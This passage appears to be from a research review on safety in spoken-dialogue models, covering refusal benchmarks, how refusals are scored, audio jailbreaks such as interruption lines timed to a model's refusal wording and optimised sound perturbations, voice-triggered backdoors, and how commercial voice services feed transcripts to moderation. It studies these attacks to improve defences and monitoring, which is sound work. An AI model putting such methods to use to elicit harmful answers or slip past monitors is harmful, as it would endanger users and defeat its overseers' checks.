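Writing also gives a model a chance to correct itself. Two models were much less unsafe after Roh and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples with written reasoning than after other fine-tuning. In some cases a model began to comply, recognised the harmful intent while reasoning, and then changed its answer.

In a more direct comparison, Liao and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe the recordings for Qwen2-Audio. Unsafe answers fell from 42 to 3 per cent for the jailbreaks in conversations and barely changed, at about 12 per cent, for a collection that includes distorted audio. They rose from 17 to 31 per cent for a third collection, which includes disguised and multilingual requests. These transcripts came from a separate recogniser, so a model that produces its own transcripts could do better or worse.

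## Refusal benchmarks for models with internal text

Refusal benchmarks measure how often a speech model refuses in ordinary use by playing it plainly worded harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and counting the refusals. Interpretability experiments can find where a refusal forms inside a model, but they don't measure how often the model refuses. Two benchmarks used the same recordings, yet one put Moshi's refusal rate at 44 per cent and the other at 90, so how refusals are counted needs as much attention as the models.

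### How Moshi learned to refuse

Moshi could not inherit refusals from its text backbone, so Défossez and colleagues trained it to refuse using synthetic spoken conversations. They generated scripts in which a user asks for something unethical or sexually explicit and Moshi declines, then converted them to audio with the speech-synthesis version of Moshi. Most of the other scripts called for a positive answer, so the team added questions with false premises, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Beijing, to teach Moshi to say no. They also varied the volume of the user's voice and added noise and echo.

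Moshi therefore learned its refusals from spoken requests. Roh and colleagues found that models that inherit their refusals from text lack this kind of safety data.

In 2024 Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi on ALERT, a set of harmful prompts about hate, self-harm, weapons, crime, sex and drugs. Moshi's safety score was 83.05 out of 100, which ranked eighth of the eleven models compared. GPT-4 scored 99.18 and Llama 2 scored 99.98, while two open text models, OLMo and Mistral, scored 85.90 and 75.45. The team attributed the industry models' lead to large amounts of private annotation and adversarial testing.

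They scored only Moshi's text, to make the comparison with text models easier, so the 83.05 says nothing direct about the audio.

### Scoring what Moshi says aloud

In a later study from the same laboratory, *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) scored Moshi's speech. They transcribed the audio with a speech recogniser and used a classifier, WildGuard, to label each answer as a refusal or compliance. Moshi scored 80.0 on ALERT, and a version with a different voice scored 78.2. Both are a little below the earlier score of 83.05, but the scoring method may account for the difference.

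Wu and colleagues also compared Moshi's text with Whisper's transcript of its speech in recorded conversations with people, including some on unsafe topics. The word error rate, which includes any mistakes by Whisper, was 5.70 per cent for the first voice and 3.78 per cent for the second. Moshi's speech therefore usually follows its text in conversation, and a written refusal probably leads to a spoken one in most cases.

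The main purpose of the study was to improve Moshi with preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse reply to the same conversation. The team built the pairs from users' live conversations, with a language model picking out bad replies and writing better ones. For a context x, a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻, training lowers

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − (β/|y⁻|) · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

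Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, |y| is the length of a reply, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one. In the preferred version, π includes only the probabilities of the text tokens.

The table shows the safety scores, all based on transcripts of the audio. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound unsafe, so a model loses marks for refusing safe requests as well as for complying with unsafe ones.

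| Training | ALERT | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| Final mix of pairs, text tokens only | 85.3 | 70.4 |
| Final mix of pairs, text and audio tokens | 81.6 | 58.2 |
| Only pairs that differ in content, text tokens only | 79.9 | 55.4 |
| Only pairs where the worse reply is silence, text tokens only | 84.5 | 69.8 |

Training on the text tokens alone changed what Moshi said aloud, and it worked better than training on both text and audio tokens. This is some of the best evidence that reply text can steer spoken refusals. It isn't conclusive, because the large network that predicts the text also supplies the information used to generate the audio, so the training could have changed the speech without going through the text.

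The last two rows are surprising because pairs that corrected only the content of replies didn't improve safety, but pairs that taught Moshi to answer instead of staying silent did. A language model wrote many of the answers in the silence pairs, so they may also have taught Moshi safe wording. The original Moshi may also have lost marks for replies that neither refused nor complied. After training on the silence pairs, its average reply grew from 21 words to 89.

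### Ten harmful requests in a row

*MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refusals last through a conversation. It used 100 conversations, each with ten requests drawn at random from 520 spoken versions of requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. The user waited for the model to finish each answer in one version of the test and interrupted it in the other. GPT-4o judged every reply.

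The benchmark covers Moshi, Freeze-Omni, VocalNet and a cascade of the recogniser SenseVoice, GPT-4o and the synthesiser ChatTTS. These systems differ in the text they write. Moshi writes its own reply but no transcript of the user, while the cascade writes both. According to *M3-DuplexBench*, Freeze-Omni joins a streaming speech encoder and decoder to a frozen text model. The text model writes the reply but receives encoded sound, not a transcript. Zhang and colleagues class VocalNet as a turn-taking model. Some such models write text before speaking and others don't, and the benchmark paper doesn't specify which kind VocalNet is.

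| System | User transcript | Reply text | Refusal rate, first request | Average over ten | Average over ten, with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | No | Yes | 90.0% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Freeze-Omni | No | Yes | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| VocalNet | Not specified | Not specified | 94.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Cascade | Yes | Yes | 96.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Refusal rates stayed high throughout, and interruptions made little difference. Freeze-Omni refused slightly more often than the cascade even though it had no user transcript, so a transcript isn't necessary for refusing plainly harmful requests. Its text model was frozen during speech training, which may help explain this, since the training couldn't weaken any tendency to refuse that the model already had.

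Small differences in the table mean little, because the first-request figures come from at most 100 conversations and the team ran each experiment only once. Moshi's 90 per cent, for example, has a margin of error of about six points either way. Each conversation also consists of ten unrelated harmful requests in a row, whereas a real user seeking harmful help would probably mix in innocent questions. A model that has just refused several times may be more likely to refuse again.

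It's also unclear whether these are refusals in text or in speech. Zhang and colleagues transcribed the audio for a separate test of dialogue quality, but they don't specify which output the safety judge received.

### When a non-answer counts as a refusal

GPT-4o was instructed to decide whether a reply contained anything that could resolve the harmful request, ignoring disclaimers and refusal statements. A model that says "I can't help with that" and then helps is therefore not counted as refusing. But silence, gibberish and off-topic remarks all count as refusals, so a broken model that never spoke would score 100 per cent.

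Moshi's results on harmless questions suggest that this matters. Zhang and colleagues gave the same systems runs of ten ordinary factual questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply attempted an answer. Moshi attempted the first question in 68.0 per cent of runs. It averaged 53.7 per cent over the first five questions and 41.9 per cent over all ten, which implies about 30 per cent over the last five. The same calculation gives a refusal rate of about 92 per cent for the last five harmful requests.

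Let a be the share of harmful requests that Moshi responds to in any meaningful way, and r the share of those that it really refuses. The measured refusal rate is then

R = (1 − a) + a · r

If Moshi responds to harmful requests as often as it attempts ordinary questions, then on the first request a is 0.68 and R is 0.90, so r is about 85 per cent. On the last five, a is 0.30 and R is 0.92, so r is about 74 per cent. Moshi would be refusing less reliably even though its measured refusal rate rose slightly. The assumption is rough, because a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" may be easier to produce than a factual answer. If so, both a and r would be higher for harmful requests.

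The 520 recordings that Zhang and colleagues reused come from an older benchmark, *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which counted the opposite way. It counted a reply as a refusal only if its text contained a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". By this measure, Moshi's refusal rate was 44.23 per cent.

Together, the two results give a rough picture of how Moshi replies to a single harmful request. About 44 per cent of replies contain a recognisable refusal, about 10 per cent contain harmful help, and the remaining 46 per cent or so contain neither. Some of that last group are probably refusals in words that the phrase list missed, and the two teams may have run Moshi with different settings. Still, the 90 per cent of replies without harmful help seems to reflect Moshi's weakness at answering questions as well as its safety training.

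### The same requests typed and spoken

Chen and colleagues also gave most of their models the harmful requests in writing, which makes VoiceBench more useful for judging what a user transcript might add. These are the refusal rates:

| Model | Typed requests | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade (Whisper and Llama 3.1) | 96.54% | 98.08% |
| DiVA | 99.23% | 98.27% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.73% | 96.73% |
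| Mini-Omni2 | 92.88% | 57.50% |
| Mini-Omni | 86.35% | 37.12% |
| VITA | 95.19% | 26.73% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.46% | 11.35% |

Chen and colleagues scored text replies, so every model in the table wrote its reply as text. Four of them still refused far less often when the request was spoken, so reply text alone doesn't restore refusals.

LLaMA-Omni is the most informative case. It uses the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the cascade, and its speech encoder comes from the same version of Whisper. It still refused 98 per cent of typed requests, so further training hadn't destroyed its refusals. Switching from text to speech, with the same weights and nearly the same words, cut its refusal rate by 87 percentage points. Poor understanding of speech can't easily explain such a large fall. LLaMA-Omni's answers to spoken open-ended questions averaged 3.70 out of 5 (Moshi's averaged 2.01),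 so it could follow many spoken requests well enough to answer them.

A typed request is like a perfect user transcript without the recording. The result therefore suggests that a transcript could help LLaMA-Omni a great deal, but probably by less than 87 points, because a model's own transcript can contain errors and the recording stays in the context.

A transcript would add almost nothing for DiVA or Qwen2-Audio, which already refused nearly all the spoken requests. GPT-4o-Audio, the one commercial speech model in the test, refused 98.65 per cent. The weak results also date from 2024, and every open model in Wang and colleagues' later test refused reliably without a jailbreak. The large gap may have been a fault of early speech models that newer training has mostly fixed, at least for blunt requests like those in AdvBench, which average 12 words and are openly harmful.

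### Training for smoother conversation

A harmful request can also build up over several turns. In Lin, Kuan and colleagues' *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), another speech model, GPT-Realtime, plays the user and moves through planned stages. The safety conversations cover 11 kinds of risk, including illegal activity, privacy and harassment. A judge model reads a transcript of the audio and scores the tested model from 1 to 5 for recognising the danger, setting limits and redirecting the user safely, so silence shouldn't earn a high score.

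With a fast-moving user, Moshi scored 3.67, Freeze-Omni 3.94 and GPT-Realtime itself 4.44. With a slower, more passive user, they scored 3.51, 4.27 and 4.53. Of the two open models, Freeze-Omni also scored higher than Moshi in MTR-DuplexBench, which gives some support to its lead here. The judge's safety scores correlated with human ratings at 0.69, which is high enough for comparing systems but not for trusting small differences.

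In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark to check whether training Moshi and PersonaPlex to converse more smoothly had side effects. In their reinforcement learning, the model generated several replies to a clip of human conversation, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. They rewarded the models for staying silent when the user paused, answering promptly, making short listening sounds and handling interruptions. A judge model also scored some replies for relevance and naturalness. None of the rewards was for safety. As in Wu and colleagues' preferred method, the training acted only on the probabilities of the text tokens.

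Training for smoother conversation can weaken safety, depending on the recordings used. PersonaPlex's safety score fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after training on Fisher, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, but stayed almost level at 3.28 after training on Seamless, which combines acted and natural conversations. Moshi's score rose in both cases, from 2.72 to 2.82 with Fisher and to 3.44 with Seamless.

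Ohashi and colleagues suggest that Fisher's friendly, agreeable style overrode some of PersonaPlex's caution. Their example clearly shows a change in style, with the trained model giving short, cooperative responses such as "Yeah" to a harmful request. It doesn't show the loss of a refusal, because the original PersonaPlex had also failed to refuse. The model card for Kyutai's *moshika rl seamless* (2026), one of the released models, also warns that the conversational style of training data can affect safety.

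Moshi's original training also used Fisher, but before the training on synthetic refusals. Ohashi and colleagues used Fisher afterwards, when the model could lose refusals it had already learned. A developer who adds conversational training to a finished model might therefore want to include refusal examples, or at least repeat the safety tests.

However, the drop of 0.26 is small. All the task scores in the paper are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 conversations per task, so a few bad ones could explain the drop. Scores also vary between laboratories. The original Moshi scored 2.72 in this study and 3.67 in Lin and colleagues' fast-paced version. That difference is much larger than the one Ohashi and colleagues attribute to Fisher.

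### Separating the text from everything else

None of these benchmarks tests whether the same model refuses differently when its internal text is turned off, or when it is told to transcribe the request first. Défossez and colleagues built a version of Moshi without the inner monologue, but they tested it on factual questions, not harmful requests. Comparisons between different systems can't isolate the effect of internal text, because the systems differ in too many other ways.

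The models differ most in their text backbones. Moshi started from a model with no refusal training, Mini-Omni from one with only half a billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' cascade from GPT-4o. Moshi's training data also included spoken refusals, while Freeze-Omni's training left its text model unchanged. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, can also change refusal rates, as Roh and colleagues' written instruction to refuse did. If Freeze-Omni refuses more often than Moshi, any of these could be the reason.

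A cleaner experiment would use the same weights, system prompt and recordings throughout, and change only the text. Asking the model to transcribe the request before it replies is the easier part. Even this needs a control, because the extra instruction and tokens might change the answer regardless of the tokens' content. Researchers could ask the same model to write an unrelated sentence of similar length before it replies. If refusals rose only when the model transcribed the request, the transcript would be the likely cause.

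Removing the reply text is harder. A model that has learned to speak from text may produce garbled speech without it, and a rule like Zhang and colleagues' would score garbled speech as perfectly safe. The judge would need to work from the audio and count refusals, harmful answers and unusable replies separately. The researchers would also have to choose a model with room to improve. Qwen2-Audio refused 96.73 per cent of VoiceBench's spoken requests, so even a perfect transcript could raise its refusal rate by only about three points. LLaMA-Omni or VITA would show a benefit if there was one.

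## Attack experiments on models with internal text

Refusal benchmarks present harmful requests plainly, but attackers can also talk over the model, add sounds to a recording, or alter the recording so slightly that a listener still hears the same words. Several groups have tested such attacks on speech models that write reply text, often with high success rates. The implications for internal text depend on whether the researchers scored the reply's text or its audio, and none of the experiments below scored both.

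### Three ways an attack can succeed

If a model produces its reply as both text and audio, a successful attack can have three outcomes. The model may comply in both. It may refuse in the text but comply in the audio, which is the dangerous kind of text-audio split. Or it may comply in the text while the audio breaks off or turns to gibberish, so the user never hears the harmful answer.

| Outcome | Score based on the text | Score based on the audio |
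|---|---|---|
| Text and audio both comply | Harmful | Harmful |
| Text refuses, audio complies | Safe | Harmful |
| Text complies, audio cut off or garbled | Harmful | Safe |

Let b be the share of replies in which both the text and the audio comply, s the share of dangerous splits, in which only the audio complies, and c the share of cut-off answers, in which only the text complies. Scoring the text gives b + c, and scoring the audio gives b + s. Researchers can calculate s − c from these totals, but not s itself. If the text and the audio were each harmful in 40 per cent of replies, they might agree every time, or 10 per cent of replies might be dangerous splits and another 10 per cent cut-off answers. To count splits, researchers have to compare the text and audio of each reply, as Li and colleagues do for ordinary conversation.

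The SpeechGPT and LLaMA-Omni experiments below scored replies by their text, so they would have counted a reply that refused in text but complied in speech as a refusal. DuplexJail, the experiment on full-duplex models, scored the audio. It would have counted such a reply as a successful attack, but couldn't have distinguished it from one that complied in both text and speech.

### Talking over a full-duplex model

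In *DUPLEX JAIL*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a well-timed remark could draw a harmful answer from a full-duplex model. After each spoken request, their program played a short recorded line into the user's audio channel. The three lines they used were the same for every request and were meant to make the model carry on as though it had already agreed to help.

The team timed the line to arrive as the request ended, after a short fixed delay, when refusal wording appeared in the model's text, or after the model finished its reply. Of the 720 requests, 520 came from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another standard set. Whisper transcribed the model's speech, and a classifier judged whether the whole response was harmful.

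They tested PersonaPlex, which writes reply text in step with its speech as Moshi does, and PersonaPlex-RL, the version that Ohashi and colleagues trained on the Seamless recordings. The other two models were FLM-Audio and BayLing-Duplex. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, averaged over three runs, for the line that worked best on PersonaPlex:

| Model | No attack | As the request ends | After a short delay | When refusal wording appears | After the reply |
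|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 6.5% | 29.3% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 9.4% | 39.9% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 37.9% |
| FLM-Audio | 19.3% | 15.1% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 41.2% | 34.2% | 15.3% | Not available | 40.3% |

The first column isn't a fair ranking of the models because only some had a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. Both versions of PersonaPlex had one, but FLM-Audio's released interface doesn't accept such instructions, and BayLing-Duplex failed to produce proper output with one.

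The attack raised the rate by 33.8 percentage points for PersonaPlex and 39.3 for PersonaPlex-RL. These increases may be somewhat inflated, because the team chose its three lines by trying candidates on PersonaPlex with the same AdvBench requests. The effect was still large on HarmBench, which the team did not use to choose the lines. The shorter of the two delays the team tried there raised the rate from 11.0 to 25.7 per cent for PersonaPlex and from 14.7 to 27.0 per cent for PersonaPlex-RL.

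Interrupting a model doesn't by itself make it comply. Four of the eight candidate lines in the paper lowered PersonaPlex's harmful rate. This fits the result in MTR-DuplexBench, where interruptions hardly changed refusal rates. Much of the effect also remained without an interruption. The most effective line still raised the harmful rate on AdvBench by 24.7 points when it was played after PersonaPlex had finished its reply. On HarmBench, speaking during the reply had no consistent advantage over speaking before or after it. For PersonaPlex, the choice of line seems to matter more than the timing.

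PersonaPlex-RL gave harmful answers more often than the original PersonaPlex with every line and at every timing in the main results, although the two had scored almost equally for safety in ordinary conversation. Training PersonaPlex-RL to handle interruptions smoothly may have made it give way more readily to a hostile user. This explanation is a guess, because PersonaPlex-RL also gave harmful answers slightly more often without an attack.

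The line in the table had little effect on FLM-Audio, but a different line at the shorter delay raised its rate from 19.3 to 29.6 per cent on AdvBench and from 6.5 to 20.2 per cent on HarmBench. FLM-Audio had started speaking by that point in only about 5 per cent of matching recordings without an interruption, so the line probably worked more as an addition to the request than as an interruption.

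Every fixed-delay attack on BayLing-Duplex lowered its rate of harmful answers. Roh and colleagues warn that this may not mean the model became safer, because the interruption may have silenced it or cut its speech short. If the model kept generating text after the interruption, these replies would belong to the third outcome, in which the harmful answer appears in the text but not in the speech. The team couldn't run the refusal-triggered attack on BayLing-Duplex because they had no access to its text as the model generated it.

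### When a written refusal doesn't last

In the refusal-triggered attack, the program watched the model's text stream for stock refusal phrases and played the line as soon as one appeared. It did so in about 84 per cent of AdvBench trials with each version of PersonaPlex. Yet across all trials, including those with no refusal phrase, 35.6 per cent of PersonaPlex's responses and 48.6 per cent of PersonaPlex-RL's were harmful when each response was judged as a whole.

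Roh and colleagues didn't count how often a refusal turned into a harmful answer, and they caution against reading the attack success rates that way. But the figures do set a minimum for how often refusal wording and harmful speech occurred in the same response. The wording was missing from about 16 per cent of trials. Even if every one of those ended in a harmful response, the remaining harmful responses must have come from trials with refusal wording:

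PersonaPlex: 35.6 − 16 ≈ 20 per cent of all trials

PersonaPlex-RL: 48.6 − 16 ≈ 33 per cent of all trials

The same calculation gives no minimum for HarmBench, because refusal wording was missing from 41 per cent of trials, which is more than the share of harmful responses. Some of the wording may also not have been a real refusal, or may have come after harmful content. Even so, the AdvBench figures are high enough to show that a model can write a refusal and still say something harmful next.

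A monitor therefore has to keep reading after a refusal. If it had approved each exchange at the first "I'm sorry", it would have passed many of these responses. It would also have no record of the interruption, because PersonaPlex doesn't transcribe the user. It would see a refusal followed by instructions, but not what caused the change.

This doesn't show that the text and audio diverged. PersonaPlex may well have written the harmful continuation as well as spoken it, since Moshi's speech usually follows its text closely. The team used the text only to time the attack and didn't score it against the audio. Scoring both would have shown whether they diverged in PersonaPlex and FLM-Audio.

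### Extra sounds for SpeechGPT

SpeechGPT normally finishes its text before it speaks, so attacking it tests chain-of-modality. In Ma, Luo and colleagues' *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), the attacker can use the model's audio tokeniser and synthesiser and measure how close the model is to giving a chosen reply. The researchers call this a white-box attack, although their attacker lacks the full access to the model's weights that the term usually implies. They searched for extra audio tokens that made a compliant answer more likely, then converted the result back into sound.

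They used ten questions from each of six forbidden categories, such as fraud and physical harm, and judged the answers mainly by hand. Plain spoken requests succeeded 23 per cent of the time on average, according to the results table (the text gives 30 per cent). With the extra sounds, the average rose to 89 per cent.

The team also made recordings entirely from optimised noise, with no spoken request. These succeeded 83 per cent of the time, which casts doubt on the idea that a user transcript protects the model, because a correct transcript of noise would contain no harmful request for the model to refuse or a monitor to flag. Ma and colleagues don't report how SpeechGPT transcribed these recordings. It may have written down a harmful request that nobody had spoken, and that transcript would still be useful as a warning even though it was wrong.

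The researchers give only one full example of a jailbreak, which shows a harmful reply in text followed by audio tokens. The text turned harmful before the speech began, so a filter could have stopped that reply before the user heard any of it. The researchers describe no separate check of the audio, so some of the successful attacks may have been harmful only in the text.

SpeechGPT is also a poor test of whether a transcript can restore refusals learned from text, because its text backbone had learned none. Writing text first didn't stop the attack in this experiment, but a model whose backbone had learned to refuse might do better.

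### Small changes to the sound for LLaMA-Omni

LLaMA-Omni is built on a text model that does refuse harmful requests. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio with perturbations, small changes to the sound wave that an attacker with full access to the model optimises to produce a particular reply. They used 246 harmful questions in synthetic voices and counted an attack as successful when the model gave an affirmative reply.

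| Input | LLaMA-Omni | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Typed transcript, given to the underlying text model | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary speech | 0% | 0% |
| Speech with random noise | 0% | 0% |
| Speech with an optimised perturbation | 91.69% | 79.47% |

The text models refused the same requests in writing, so the attack must work through the sound. This suggests that transcribing the user's speech could help defend against it. A cascade could benefit directly, provided the perturbation didn't also cause errors in its speech recogniser. The benefit is less certain in chain-of-modality, because the recording stays in the context. Djanibekov and colleagues didn't test this.

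Djanibekov and colleagues' result of zero for LLaMA-Omni on ordinary speech is hard to reconcile with other results. In VoiceBench, the model refused only about 11 per cent of spoken requests. In *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) played it 100 unperturbed recordings of harmful requests, and a judge model classified 49 per cent of its responses as compliant. Djanibekov and colleagues may have missed harmful answers because they looked for affirmative wording, and some harmful answers may have begun in another way.

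Fang and colleagues' attack also used perturbations, and it raised LLaMA-Omni's rate from 49 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent, depending on how much of the recording it altered. This gain of about 23 points is far smaller than the 92 in SPIRIT. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) left out requests that succeeded without an attack and reported rates between 46 and 64 per cent for LLaMA-Omni, which they rank as the most resistant of eight models. If all the requests that already worked still worked under Fang and colleagues' attack, it succeeded on (72 − 49) / (100 − 49), or about 45 per cent, of the rest, which would roughly agree with *AudioJailbreak*.

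The effect was larger on models that refuse well. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-Omni went from 0 to 87 per cent and Qwen2.5-Omni from 1 to 65 per cent. Near-perfect refusal of plainly spoken requests therefore did not predict how these models would behave under attack.

Djanibekov and colleagues noticed that LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio sometimes gave the harmful answer first and then added a refusal. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, suggests that the perturbation steers the opening of the reply before the model's safety training takes effect. A monitor that judged these replies by their last sentence would miss the harmful answer, just as one that stopped at PersonaPlex's first "I'm sorry" would miss what came after it.

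The perturbations are also fragile. Running the recordings through an ordinary noise-reduction program before Qwen2-Audio received them raised the share of failed attacks from 20.5 to 99.2 per cent, but lowered the model's score for answering harmless questions from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10. The researchers' own defence, which replaced some of the model's internal activations with values from a cleaner recording, blocked up to 99 per cent of attacks with almost no loss of quality. However, the safety test took those values from the original, unaltered recording, which a real defender wouldn't have.

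### Whether the text would give the attack away

In experiments by Djanibekov and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, an attack succeeded only if the model's reply text complied with the request. A monitor with access to that text would therefore have had evidence of compliance to detect, although an affirmative opening doesn't always lead to useful instructions. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it follows partly from the design of the attacks. The researchers optimised the recordings to change the text, and no monitor was reading it, so they had no reason to keep the text looking harmless.

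A user transcript would be much less useful against an attack that hides the request. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes perturbations that make harmless speech draw harmful replies from Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Five listeners correctly identified the harmless wording in all 330 of their checks, while human raters judged 78.3 per cent of a sample of the models' replies harmful. An accurate transcript of these recordings would look innocent, and only the reply would show that something had gone wrong. So reply text may be more useful to a monitor, even though a user transcript may do more to help a model refuse.

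Checks on the user's audio can miss attacks too. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a safety classifier that screens spoken requests before ten open models receive them. The classifier lowered the average attack success rate from 24.5 to 16.5 per cent, but the success rate of the strongest attack, which tried many ways of speaking the same request, fell only from 45.8 to 44.1 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1 to 30.7 per cent. The team didn't test a filter on the models' replies, which would have shown more directly what reply text offers.

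Restoring text-level refusal wouldn't solve the problem by itself either. In *The Alignment Curse* (2026), written jailbreaks had the highest average success rate across five models that accept both text and audio. A perfect user transcript could at best make a speech model as resistant as its text backbone, which attackers can already jailbreak.

It's also uncertain how well results from text-only replies apply when a model is speaking. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two modes in Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, using the same spoken questions. The internal text that accompanied speech was substantially less accurate than the text-only replies. The comparison doesn't cover refusals, but a model whose answers change when it speaks might also refuse more or less often.

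Low attack success rates need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones, since an attack can fail because the model breaks down rather than because it refuses. For example, *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that an attack based on tone of voice often made Qwen2.5-Omni produce random or unreadable output.

### Splits and backdoors

No published attack appears to have made a model refuse in text while complying in audio. This is possible in principle, because the audio depends on other inputs as well as the text. Feng and colleagues' survey groups attacks by whether they change the words, the way of speaking, the sound wave or the model's internal representations. It has no category for attacks that make a model's speech differ from its text, and it defines success by a single response.

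The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that splits are hard to cause, because an attack in one of these experiments could have caused one by accident without anyone noticing.

An attacker could also use a backdoor, which is a hidden rule trained into a model so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used one person's natural voice as the trigger. When that person spoke, the compromised model replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase. The attack worked on 90.2 per cent of the person's recordings with Whisper and 92.4 per cent with the larger of two Qwen2.5-Omni models, while other speakers usually got a normal transcript.

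In other versions, the model reversed the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing "not", or added an instruction that the speaker never gave. When text-based AI agents in a simulated bank received transcripts with an added instruction, they made the harmful transfer in up to 87.5 per cent of cases. Further fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor.

This attack makes the user transcript differ from what the user said, but it does not make the reply text differ from the reply audio. It is still a serious problem for a monitor that relies on the model's own transcript, since the attacker controls what the monitor reads. A separate, uncompromised recogniser would reveal the mismatch between the transcript and the user's speech. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) traces how backdoors spread through the parts of a speech model, but its tests cover transcription and recognising a speaker's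 emotion, gender or age, not spoken replies.

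## Commercial voice systems and the text they expose

Researchers can read Moshi's text stream token by token, but with a commercial voice service they get only the text that the vendor sends back. OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer speech-to-speech services that also return transcripts of both speakers. These transcripts resemble the user transcripts and reply text of the open models, but some come from a separate recogniser and so aren't internal text.

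### Who writes each transcript

The table below draws on OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, Google's *Live API* reference and, for Nova Sonic, Amazon's *Handling output events with the bidirectional API*.

| Transcript | Who writes it | When it arrives | Warning that it may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, user | A separate recogniser | Before or after the reply | Yes, "a rough guide" |
| OpenAI Realtime, reply | The model, by OpenAI's description | In pieces during the reply | None given |
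| Gemini Live, user | Not specified | In no guaranteed order | None given |
| Gemini Live, reply | Not specified | Close to the matching audio | None given |
| Nova Sonic, user | Probably the speech model | Before the reply | None given |
| Nova Sonic, planned reply | The speech model | Before the audio | The label "speculative" |
| Nova Sonic, final reply | Not specified | After the audio | None given |

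OpenAI's Realtime models take in audio directly, so the recogniser's transcript may not match what the speech model understood. The transcript can help a monitor, but the speech model doesn't read it. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) explains how developers can ask the speech model for its own transcript, which avoids some of the recogniser's errors. But the model has to process the audio again in a separate request, and the new transcript stays out of the conversation, so it can't influence the reply either.

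Google mentions a "speech recognition model" that developers can tune towards particular names and jargon, but doesn't say which model writes each transcript. According to *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer said "My wifi doesn't work" and got the transcript "My wife isn't well", but the model correctly answered the remark about wifi. This is a single report about an older Gemini 2.5 model, but it suggests that the reply didn't depend on the transcript.

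Google transcribes speech verbatim by default. It also offers a "smart" mode that removes false starts and applies the user's spoken corrections. This makes captions easier to read but could hide evidence from a safety check. If someone asks how to hurt a neighbour and then says "I mean help a neighbour", the transcript may keep only the second version.

Amazon's sequence of a user transcript, then a planned reply, then speech looks most like chain-of-modality. *Event flow sequence* gives the same order for the newer Nova 2 Sonic. The speech model probably writes the user transcript itself, since Amazon describes it as the model's understanding of the speech and Amazon's technical report lists speech recognition among the tasks its unified model supports. However, the model may not generate the messages in the order the server sends them.

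Nova Sonic's final text is supposed to record what the model said. Its value for safety depends on how Amazon produces it. If Amazon runs a speech recogniser on the generated audio, the final text could reveal where the speech differed from the planned text. If the service only cuts the planned text off where the user interrupted, the final text would repeat a written refusal even if the model had complied aloud.

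GPT-Live, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026, also streams captions for both speakers. It has no event to mark the end of each spoken reply, according to OpenAI's migration guide. In *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, OpenAI tells developers to track transcript text and played audio separately, so the captions alone don't show how much the user has heard.

### How moderation uses the text

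OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an earlier voice mode that moderated conversations by running a text classifier on transcripts of the user's audio and the model's audio. The system blocked the output if either transcript contained certain serious kinds of harm. For erotic and violent speech, the classifier checked the user transcript for a request for such speech.

The card leaves open how OpenAI transcribed the model's speech, so it's unclear whether this check could have caught a text-audio split.

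Some failures don't appear in the words. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI built a classifier that checks the audio during generation and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the approved one. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. This shows that a vendor can check live audio directly, although recognising a voice is a different task from judging whether an answer is harmful.

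OpenAI also converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech and scored transcripts of GPT-4o's spoken replies. The model scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe answers in text and 0.93 in audio, so most of its refusals carried over to speech.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs "as the conversation unfolds". If a check finds possible harm, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text, or end the call. The card doesn't specify whether these checks run on transcripts, audio, or both.

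### What a late check cannot recall

A check that runs during playback may finish too late. Suppose a harmful sentence starts S seconds into a reply, and its full text is available T seconds after playback begins. If the check takes C seconds and stopping the sound takes N, the user hears

max(0, T + C + N − S)

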